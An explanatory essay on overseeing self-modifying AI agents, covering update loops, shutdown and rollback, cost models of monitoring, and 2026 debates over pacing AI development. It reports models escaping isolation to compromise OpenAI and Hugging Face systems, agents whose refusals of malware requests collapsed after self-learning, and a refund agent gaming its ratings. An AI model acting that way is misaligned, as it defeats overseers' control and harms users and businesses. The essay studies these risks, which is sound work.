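# Monitoring AI Systems That Change Themselves and Keeping the Means to Shut Them Down

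## How AI systems change after they are built

Some AI systems keep changing after their developers release them. They keep notes on past tasks, write new tools, rearrange the steps they follow and, in some cases, retrain the model at their core. A self-modifying system is an AI system whose own activity changes its later behaviour in one of these ways. Such a system will later differ from the one testers examined before release, so its safety depends partly on what people can still do after release. Many people think society should take the benefits of these systems while watching for unexpected behaviour and keeping a working way to stop them.

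### Training, weights and agents

A modern AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that runs them. The weights determine what output the model gives for any input. A training program sets them automatically. It gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. After a great many repetitions, the model predicts text well. The developer then adds a shorter stage, post-training, which uses human ratings, worked examples and automatically checked tasks to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses dangerous ones. Then training stops and the developer releases the model.

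Once a model is built, its weights ordinarily stay the same. A chatbot that picks up a user's name during a conversation has not changed its weights. The name is in the text that the surrounding program sends to the model with each new message, and the chatbot no longer has the name once that text is removed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, accordingly describes deployed language models as largely static.

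An agent is an AI system that acts through tools over many steps. A program around the model carries out each action the model chooses, such as running code, opening a web page or sending email, and returns the result so the model can choose the next action. The program has its own files, which can change while the model's weights stay fixed.

Chen and colleagues sort agents by what happens to this stored material. A stateful agent keeps memory or files from one turn to the next. An adaptive agent also updates them from experience. A self-evolving agent, their term for a self-modifying system, makes those updates inside its own working loop, where they can alter what it does later. A help-desk bot that writes a page after each call and later consults those pages is self-evolving by this definition, but one that only looks up answers in a fixed manual is not.

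### Four places where a system can change

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), an experimental study of how such agents go wrong, divides an agent into four parts that it can alter: its model, memory, tools and workflow. The survey by Chen and colleagues uses nearly the same division.

Changing the model means changing its weights, usually by having the system produce its own training material. SEAgent, one of the systems in the study, operates a desktop computer. It picks out its recent failures, finds the steps that caused them and trains on tasks of rising difficulty built around those steps. An everyday version would be an office assistant that keeps getting spreadsheet formulas wrong, practises overnight and starts the next morning with different weights. This is the hardest kind of change to inspect, because no line in the file corresponds to "better at spreadsheets",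 and the same adjustment can affect behaviour that has nothing to do with spreadsheets. (Models that had trained themselves in this general way scored worse on safety tests afterwards, Shao and colleagues found.)

Memory is mostly plain text, so people can read it and delete it. A personal assistant that notes that its user is vegetarian, and stops suggesting steakhouses, has changed through memory alone. Memory is awkward because an entry can sit unused and then affect a decision when a search brings it back. Chen and colleagues also distinguish permission to store something from authority to act on it. For example, an assistant may be allowed to keep a copy of an email without being allowed to follow instructions in it.

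Tools are programs that the agent can call. An agent that merges bank statements every month may write a short script to do it and keep the script for reuse. Some agents also fetch code from public sites such as GitHub. Reusing code saves work, but any flaw in it carries over to every later job that uses it, and outside code may contain a backdoor that leaks data.

The workflow is the order of steps and, where several agents work together, the rules for what each passes to the others. After several successful bookings, a travel-booking agent might adopt a routine of searching, comparing options, asking the user and paying. If the user always agreed, a process that optimises for speed could remove the step of asking. AFlow, another system in the study by Shao and colleagues, writes workflows as code and searches among variants with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many branches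 and explores those that have scored well in more depth.

Information also moves between these places. A remark on a web page is harmless while an agent only reads it. It matters more once the agent saves it to memory, and more still once the agent turns it into a rule or a script that runs without being reconsidered. Chen and colleagues organize their survey around this movement because an inspector who looks at memory, tools and workflow separately can miss the step at which information gained more influence over the agent's behavior.

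### The update loop

Whatever part changes, the process has the same shape. Shao and colleagues write it as a formula. Let $\theta$ be the agent's current state, all four parts together. The agent takes on a task and leaves behind a trajectory $\tau$, the record of the situations it met and the actions it took. Feedback $r$ follows, either from outside (a test passes, a customer leaves five stars) or from the agent's own critique of its work. An update function $f$ then produces the next state:

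$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

The system's new state is a function $f$ of its old state, what it did ($\tau$), and the feedback it got ($r$). Designers try to choose the $f$ that gives the largest total $\sum_i u(\tau_i, r_i)$ over a series of tasks, where $u$ is usually some measure of performance. If $u$ and $r$ leave out a value, this process has no mechanism for preserving it.

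In one example, a customer-service agent refunds a customer for a broken kettle and gets a top rating, then refunds a second customer and gets another top rating. Its memory now links refunds with good ratings. After enough rounds, it starts to offer refunds to people who never asked for one. No attacker has interfered and no component has failed. The ratings measure how pleased customers are, but not what the refunds cost the shop.

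The formula also shows why a test at release goes out of date. After a hundred tasks, the state is the result of applying $f$ a hundred times, each time to data that did not exist during testing. A good result for $\theta_0$ is evidence about $\theta_{100}$ only to the extent that somebody knows what $f$ tends to do.

Chen and colleagues divide $f$ into several steps. Part of the system proposes candidate updates. A selection rule picks one of them, or none, using an estimate of how useful each would be and a condition that represents the required safety and authorization evidence. A last step commits the chosen update, revises it, ignores it or quarantines it. The natural place for a check is between proposal and commitment. But an update that passes the check has only met the requirements that someone thought to write down, and being useful on one task does not authorize its use everywhere.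 Chen and colleagues suggest that repeated selection for local success could by itself produce drift, meaning a gradual change in behaviour away from what people tested. They present this as a possible mechanism and do not claim that usefulness and safety must diverge.

### Self-updating, retraining and building a successor

The phrase "self-improving AI" can refer to three arrangements that call for rather different precautions.

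When a deployed AI system updates itself during use, changes can take effect before anyone has looked at them. Copies that were identical at release can also become different, because their users give them different work and different feedback.

Retraining by the developer differs from a system changing itself because employees choose the data and decide when the new version is ready. The company collects conversations and ratings from its users, filters them, trains a new version, tests it and releases it, perhaps under the same product name. To users, it may look as though the system learned by itself. Shao and colleagues treat control over data as a main difference between ordinary fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and self-evolution. People who fine-tune a model can add safety examples, but they have much less room to do so when an agent gathers its own experience. The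 line between retraining and self-updating is a little blurred, because some deployments automatically select or load a model update for later tasks. If nobody reviews that update, the arrangement has the risks of self-updating, whatever the vendor calls it.

An AI system can help build the next model without changing itself. A model that writes training code for its successor has the same weights afterward. Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which is then even better at building AI. The second part of this definition is harder to meet, since plenty of software helps engineers write better software without starting a cycle in which each generation speeds up the next.

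### How far AI has gone in building AI

*When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two views of the use of AI in AI research. Some observers see it as the start of a path to fully automated research, with capabilities accelerating rapidly and people less able to understand and control the result. Others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

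The amount of code that AI writes has grown fast. AI generated 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by fall 2025 and 75 percent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review that code. Google also reported that agents and developers together finished one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. These figures describe programming, but research also needs ideas, computing power for experiments, and judgement about which results to trust, so tripling AI's share of the code does not necessarily make progress anywhere near three times as fast.

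Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some components of the work are being automated while humans remain involved.

The following month the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI helps design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug successor models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs on its own, and said that humans would retain oversight of it.

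The two statements conflict less than they appear to. Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that assists researchers, which is a weaker claim than a self-reinforcing cycle. Such help can be a major factor in recent gains without significantly speeding up the research process as a whole. Timing may also matter, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and the October report concerns the earliest of them. But releasing several models quickly, with different trade-offs between speed and depth, does not necessarily mean that capability is growing faster. The October finding probably deserves more weight for now, because it rests on an assessment of the whole research process, while the November statement is an executive's account of what drove a successful autumn. However, the October finding is older, and two months can matter in this field.

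According to *The Actual Reason Why Google "Fell Out" of the AI Race*, a commentary in The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" a sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna, though many tasks still require human supervision. Post-training shapes much of how a model behaves, including what it refuses, so delegating it is more consequential than delegating routine coding. The same commentary cites a forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%.

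### Wiener's argument of 1960

This worry is older than the technology. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, set it out in a lecture in December 1959. In the printed version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which appeared in *Science* the next May, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that a machine must therefore always remain open to human interference.

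His main example was a program that played checkers. A simple version scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. The learning version periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would have best separated the wins from the losses, and continues playing with those weights. This is already the update loop, in which an old state, a record of actions, and feedback produce a new state. After 10 to 20 hours of play, the program could beat the person who had written it. It was still weak in the endgame, where the same weights no longer suited a nearly empty board.

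Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but he argued that they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task, when their criticism can no longer change anything. Similarly, a driver with working brakes will still hit a wall if he sees it too late. Being able to stop the machine is also not enough, because the operator must know when to do it. Wiener compared this with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the patient's muscles are sound but the patient can no longer sense their position and so cannot stand up. With a machine that handles data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently once the machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

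Speed and ignorance are separate problems here, although Wiener tends to treat them as one. In another of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory runs slowly enough for a person to oversee, but the owner was not looking at the right figures. The refund agent is much more like the bottle factory than the car, and a faster off switch would not have helped with the agent or the factory. Wiener also saw a difficulty in wanting a machine to be both clever and obedient: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He argued this by analogy with slavery, without experimental evidence.

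His evidence was thin, since it came from a board game with nothing at stake, but AI companies have since raised the concern about speed in their own safety documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, an assessment under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, lists, among other threats, that AI progress could speed up enough to make it hard for human oversight and governance to respond in time. It also calls threat models of this kind abstract, uncertain and novel.

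The basic ways to keep control of a changing system are monitoring, shutdown and rollback. Monitoring means that a person, a program or another model inspects the system's activity and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory had no such check. Shutdown means halting the system or cutting off what it needs to run, which Wiener's driver attempts too late. Rollback, for which Wiener had no example, means returning the system to an earlier saved version. It does not undo the system's effects on the rest of the world. Rolling back the refund agent would remove the bad lesson from its memory but would not recover the money the shop lost.

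## The case for going ahead under watch, and its conditions

The case for going ahead with self-modifying systems while keeping watch over them rests on four premises:

1. The benefits are large, so holding the technology back also does harm.
2. Some dangers show only in use, so longer testing before release would not reveal them.
3. People can notice these dangers early, while the damage is still small.
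4. People can then stop the system.

The case for going ahead depends on all of these premises. If longer testing would reveal every danger, it would be better to test for longer. If nobody could notice a failure in time, an off switch would be of little use, as Wiener argued in 1960. Large benefits and dangers that longer testing would miss are reasons to go ahead, but only if people can notice failures early and stop the system. The refund agent would probably meet these conditions, since a shop can count its refunds every week and restore the agent's memory from last month. An agent that writes flawed code into the software of thousands of companies might not.

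The update loop shows why some dangers appear only in use, but models can also do harm before release, so monitoring has to begin in the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity evaluations on models with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the models' abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

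### Two measured benefits

The evidence on benefits is good in places, and some of the best comes from breast cancer screening. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the other group 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Lund University explains that the software marked suspicious findings and gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, so at least one radiologist still looked at every examination.

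The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse, and narrowly succeeded. They did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

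Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. This share is called recall, and engineers also use it to evaluate programs that monitor AI systems. The false alarm rate, the share of healthy women wrongly flagged, was 1.5% in both groups. Recall improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

The trial also shows how long it can take to notice harm. The last women joined in December 2022, but the results did not appear until January 2026, because a missed cancer can take two years to be found. A system that updated itself every month would have changed about 24 times before anyone could count all the cancers its first version had missed.

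Microsoft's diagnosis study, published in *Science* in October 2026, reported a larger effect, but its evidence is weaker. The company's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that, like a panel of doctors, question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. Generalist physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet search and 22% without, according to the Korean news report *Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026). On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

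The comparison somewhat favors the AI. Sizov (2026) points out in *Microsoft Says Its AI Surpasses Doctors’ Diagnoses in Complex Cases*, a Ukrainian report, that hospitals normally give such hard cases to specialists or teams of doctors, none of whom took part. An earlier version of the study put the doctors at a greater disadvantage by barring them from consulting search engines, textbooks and colleagues. They diagnosed 19.9% of the cases, compared with the system's 85%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also did not establish what would happen to real patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

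Both studies compare AI with doctors, but neither measures what a system gains by changing itself. The case for self-modifying systems depends on that gain. If a frozen version that developers retrain and retest once a year would deliver 95% of the benefit, only the remaining 5% counts in favour of letting the system update itself.

### A simple model

A short formula shows how good the oversight has to be. Let $B$ be the benefit if all goes well, $p$ the chance of a serious failure, $L$ the loss if such a failure runs its course, $c$ the cost of oversight, and $r$ the chance that people notice a failure and stop it in time. Going ahead is worthwhile on average if

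$$(1-p)B - p(1-r)L - c > 0$$

The first term is the benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. The second is the loss multiplied by the chance that a failure happens and nobody stops it. A failure that people do stop in time costs nothing here except the lost benefit. Solving for $r$ gives the minimum quality of oversight:

$$r > 1 - \frac{(1-p)B - c}{pL}$$

Suppose that $p=0.1$ and that, in any unit, $B=100$ and $c=5$. The numerator is then $90-5=85$. With a loss of 1,000, the denominator is 100, so $r$ must be above 0.15. With a loss of 10,000, $r$ must be above 0.915.

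| Loss if a failure runs its course | Required $r$ when $p=0.1$ | Required $r$ when $p=0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | none | none |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | none |
| 10,000 | 0.915 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.9915 | 0.906 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows $p$ or $L$ for an advanced self-modifying system. But whatever their values, when the possible loss grows tenfold, the share of failures that may slip through shrinks tenfold, here from 85% to 8.5% to 0.85%. Oversight that is more than good enough for a help-desk bot can therefore be far too weak for a system that runs a power grid.

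The value of $r$ is the chance of noticing a failure multiplied by the chance of then stopping it in time. If a monitor catches 95% of failures and the stop works in time for 95% of those, $r$ is about 0.90. That is too low when the loss is 10,000, even though both parts sound reliable.

Prevention can do more than detection. At a loss of 10,000, cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% lowers the required $r$ from 0.915 to 0.06. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, stresses that the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it, and thinks it is a mistake to treat the probability of disaster as fixed (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He is surely right about $p$ in general, but it doesn't follow that companies can make $p$ small enough for the most capable systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,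 complains that Amodei asserts that they can more than he argues for it.

### False alarms and competition

The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags a sound system with probability $f$, and the system's owner then scraps it. The benefit term becomes $(1-p)(1-f)B$. With $f=0.2$, the required $r$ rises from 0.15 to 0.33 for a loss of 1,000, and from 0.915 to 0.933 for a loss of 10,000.

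Making a monitor more sensitive usually raises both $r$ and $f$, so its owner has to trade one against the other. In this example, the false alarms reduce the benefit by 18 units. If a failure would cause a loss of 1,000, accepting them is worthwhile only if $r$ rises by at least 18 percentage points. If the loss would be 10,000, a rise of less than two points is enough. So it makes sense to use a more sensitive monitor where failure would cause a very large loss, and a less sensitive one elsewhere. However, real operators may start to ignore alarms if false ones are frequent, which would lower $r$ again.

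Leaving out competition is a more serious omission, because the formula assumes a single decision-maker who gets all the benefit and bears all the loss. A company can lose no more than it owns. If a failure would cost society 10,000 but the company at most 1,000, the company breaks even with an $r$ of 0.15, while society needs 0.915. Legal liability narrows this gap but cannot close it when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Mowshowitz likewise calls liability vital but insufficient on its own.

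Competition makes matters worse. If another company will release a similar system anyway, a company that stays out gives up the benefit and leaves much of the danger in place. Each company can then be right, from its own point of view, to go ahead, but together they run a risk that none of them would choose for everyone. We can still use the formula to work out what would be best for society, but not to predict what companies will do.

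### Waiting, and choices that cannot be undone

Even for a single careful decision-maker, a positive result is not enough to decide whether to go ahead, because it compares going ahead only with never going ahead, and waiting might be better than both.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the reason in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a paper about developing wild land. Suppose that flooding a valley for a dam would bring in 50, and that the valley left alone is equally likely to be worth nothing or 90. A survey next year will show which. Flooding it now is worth 5 on average, the dam's 50 minus an expected 45 for the valley, so a simple calculation favours the dam. But an owner who waits for the survey can build if the valley is worthless and leave it alone otherwise. That is worth 25 on average, less any loss from a year's delay.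 The difference comes from keeping the choice open until the information arrives, and Arrow and Fisher showed that it matters even to someone who does not mind risk.

The same reasoning applies to an AI release. With a loss of 1,000 and an $r$ of 0.5, going ahead in the model above is worth $90-50-5=35$. Suppose that a year's delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, and that research during the year would identify a share $s$ of the systems that would fail, which the company then scraps. Waiting is worth $81-50(1-s)-5$, or $26+50s$. This is more than 35 if the research identifies more than 18% of the systems that would fail. If it identifies none, waiting is worth 9 less than going ahead.

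The value of waiting therefore depends on where information comes from. In Arrow and Fisher's model, it arrives whether or not anyone builds. Supporters of early release think that much of the important information about AI comes only from using it, in which case $s$ is close to zero and people learn little by waiting. They are right about some failures, such as the refund agent's, but researchers can study many others in a laboratory or in a release to a few hundred users. People can also undo more of a small release.

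If a system can be reliably stopped and rolled back, waiting is less valuable because release closes off fewer choices. This is probably the best answer that supporters of going ahead under watch can give to Arrow and Fisher. The argument fails where stopping the system would not repair the damage, for example after an agent has leaked medical records or copies of a model have spread to computers its developer does not control.

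Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) combines learning and irreversibility in a model where a new technology speeds up growth but may cause a disaster, and industries that adopt it may be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe, so the best course is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. Surprisingly, if the damage grows in proportion to how productive the technology is, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage.

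This learning works less well for self-modifying systems than in the model. Ten years without an incident are good evidence about a technology that doesn't change, but a system that updates every week goes through some forty versions in ten months, so most of the versions observed in that time no longer exist.

Losses on the scale of human extinction raise another difficulty, since it is not obvious what number to put in for $L$. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, avoids choosing one in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years $T$ to run it, so as to maximise

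$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0 e^{gT})$$

where $\delta$ is the yearly risk, $g$ the growth rate, $c_0$ consumption at the start and $u$ the wellbeing that people get from consumption. It should stop when $g = \delta v$, where $v$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI then adds as much consumption as the extra risk takes away in expected life.

Jones starts with a $v$ of 6. The yearly risk is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, while yearly growth adds 10%, so society should begin. As people get richer, $v$ rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. If wellbeing grows with the logarithm of consumption, $v$ reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people consume 55 times as much, and the chance that everyone has died is about one in three. With a standard function in which extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk-aversion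 coefficient of 2), society should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Both functions are common in economics, so Jones's model can't be used to decide how much risk to take, but it does show how much the answer depends on the choice of function, which usually passes without comment. Jones also finds that much larger risks become acceptable if AI lengthens lives, because the gain and the loss are then both measured in years of life.

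Suppose monitoring and shutdown prevented half of the catastrophes in this example, so that the yearly risk fell to 0.5%. In the more cautious version, the best stopping time would move from four and a half years to eleven. The total risk would rise slightly, from 4.4% to 5.3%, because society would use the extra safety to continue for longer. Oversight can therefore benefit society without reducing the total risk.

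### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could easily change its course but do not know enough about its effects to say how. By the time they do, the technology has become so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised favoring choices that would be cheap to correct if they turned out to be wrong.

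The case for going ahead under watch allows for the early half of this dilemma but depends on avoiding the late half, because people must still be able to stop a system once they have learned what is wrong with it. Switching the system off may be technically easy, but doing without it can get harder every year. Suppose that AI lets a screening service manage with half as many radiologists, and that hospitals train fewer of them. If a fault appears ten years later, the service can switch off the software in a minute, but it cannot go back to having two radiologists read each scan, because there are no longer enough radiologists. Keeping the means to shut a system down therefore includes keeping the people and procedures that would take over its work.

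Amodei's change of mind fits the pattern. In September 2026 he said that the 2023 proposals to pause AI had made little sense, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. Studying those models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Current models offer plenty to study, but slowing down has also become harder. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the pressure from investors to release new models.

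Governments may not keep up either. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Within four years, models went from barely producing one sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the big AI companies. A law that takes four years to pass could easily come too late for compliance to be cheap.

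### How fast to go

OpenAI has argued that governments should agree on basic safeguards now and strengthen the rules as they learn from experience and capabilities grow, rather than wait for a perfect policy. The case for going ahead under watch requires people to notice failures, stop, and change their methods, and the company can point to its own behaviour after the Hugging Face incident as an example. In August 2026 it said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra, and slowed its development, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also sets out work on securing the company's research environments, monitoring more of what its models write as they reason, and alignment research.

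Learning by stages works well only if the first bad failure is small enough that people can still learn from it. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Although this is one executive's forecast, and the incident involving OpenAI's agents did little economic harm, it illustrates the risk of relying on failures to learn. OpenAI has since moved towards firmer limits. In a memo of November 30, its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

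Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In November he proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government power over the pace of development. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Part of his reason is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because AI now helps build it. The Straits Times reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own research, so the effect may depend on the company or on how it is measured.

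Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), it has also put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei calls "very substantial", and moved over 100 staff to safety work. The company says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That is a fairly good answer to anyone who asks what a pause would be used for, although the count is a poor guide to how serious the issues were.

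Critics who want a full stop think this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop because slowing to 50 isn't enough. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days, as in Anthropic's voluntary version, would then add at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in Amodei's proposal for the law, would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. By that measure, the legal proposal is serious and the voluntary version is mostly a gesture. Even 12 to 18 months is an upper limit, since older models could keep helping with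 research during each wait.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than any speed limit. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, as *Reason* describes in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The formula offers some support for a ban, because if the loss is large enough, the required $r$ is too close to 1 for any real monitor to reach. A ban on superintelligence also need not take away the benefits that researchers have already measured. Software that sorts mammograms is not superintelligent, and Microsoft's diagnosis system got its best results from existing models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their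 most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would lose great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The point about other states is the strongest, because a ban that only careful countries obey could leave development to careless ones. It also supports seeking an international agreement, which Amodei favors. He hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If that came true, delay would do great harm, but it is a forecast and should count for less than a trial result. A ban also needs a workable definition. If its list of precursor traits covers models already in use,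 as the *Reason* headline has it, the ban would take away some of the measured benefits.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and that keep smaller rivals out. Sacks argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb but which don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of this suspicion but wants regulation. Karpf thinks an unrestrained race between a few companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the company that is winning decide how fast everyone should go. A company can also profit from a good rule, so Anthropic's motives don't settle whether this one is worth having.

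Sacks's point about costs holds up in the model. Without oversight, a small firm's custom model with a benefit of 4, a 10% chance of failure and a possible loss of 10 is worth $3.6-1=2.6$. If the law imposes oversight at a cost of 5, the custom model is not worth running even if the oversight catches every failure. An exemption for systems that can do little damage would solve this, but a system's size doesn't reliably indicate how much damage it can do. Safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen note. A better rule would tie oversight to the loss a system could cause. Regulators would then have to re-estimate that loss as the system changed, since a custom model that learns new tools may no longer be low-risk.

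## How behaviour drifts as a system learns, and how the drift is measured

A system can become less safe by learning from ordinary work, even if nobody attacks it and nothing it learns from is harmful. Shao and colleagues call this misevolution and looked for it in each of the four parts of itself that an agent can change. In most of their experiments, they gave the agent the same safety test before and after it learned.

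### Safety before and after learning

Their test of memory used a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model. The agent worked through a collection of real software bugs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for malicious programs. Without the saved strategies, it refused 99.4% of the requests and produced the harmful program for 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4%, produced the program for 20.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded for the remaining 25%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the change came from the saved notes about fixing bugs.

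Changes to the weights also made models less safe. In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. Every model trained this way gave fewer safe answers afterwards. Shao and colleagues tested two of them every tenth step over 200 training steps and saw a gradual decline. SEAgent, the desktop agent that practises on its own failures, avoided phishing sites and refused harmful instructions before it trained itself, but did neither afterwards. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

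In the workflow experiment, AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps to make it better at short programming exercises. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate of harmful results rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow, which wrote three answers and then picked the best, looked harmless. But the selection step tended to choose the more detailed answer, and a more detailed answer to a request for malware is more dangerous. In one case it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

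The results for tools are weaker evidence of drift. Eight models were each tested on 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool saved during the first task could cause a security problem in the second. On average, 65.5% of the runs were unsafe, but the researchers did not report how often the same models would have made the same mistakes without a saved tool. They also hid malicious code in popular GitHub projects and offered these to agents as possible tools. The best model rejected only 7.28% of them, which is a serious weakness, but one that requires an attacker to exploit.

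### The refund shortcut

The refund agent described in earlier sections comes from the same study, in which Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The size of the collapse is uncertain because, with only ten queries per test, each query moves the result by ten points. Still, the logs show that one lucky experience can be enough to cause a collapse, whereas the self-trained models got worse gradually.

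A larger experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote the agent's past experiences themselves, and in each case a shortcut had always earned good feedback. In one case, a medical agent's soothing replies had pleased earlier patients, and it advised a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, and they never did so when they had no memory. Because the researchers planted the shortcut, the 71.8% measures how readily models follow a bad lesson once they have it, not how often they would learn one on their own.

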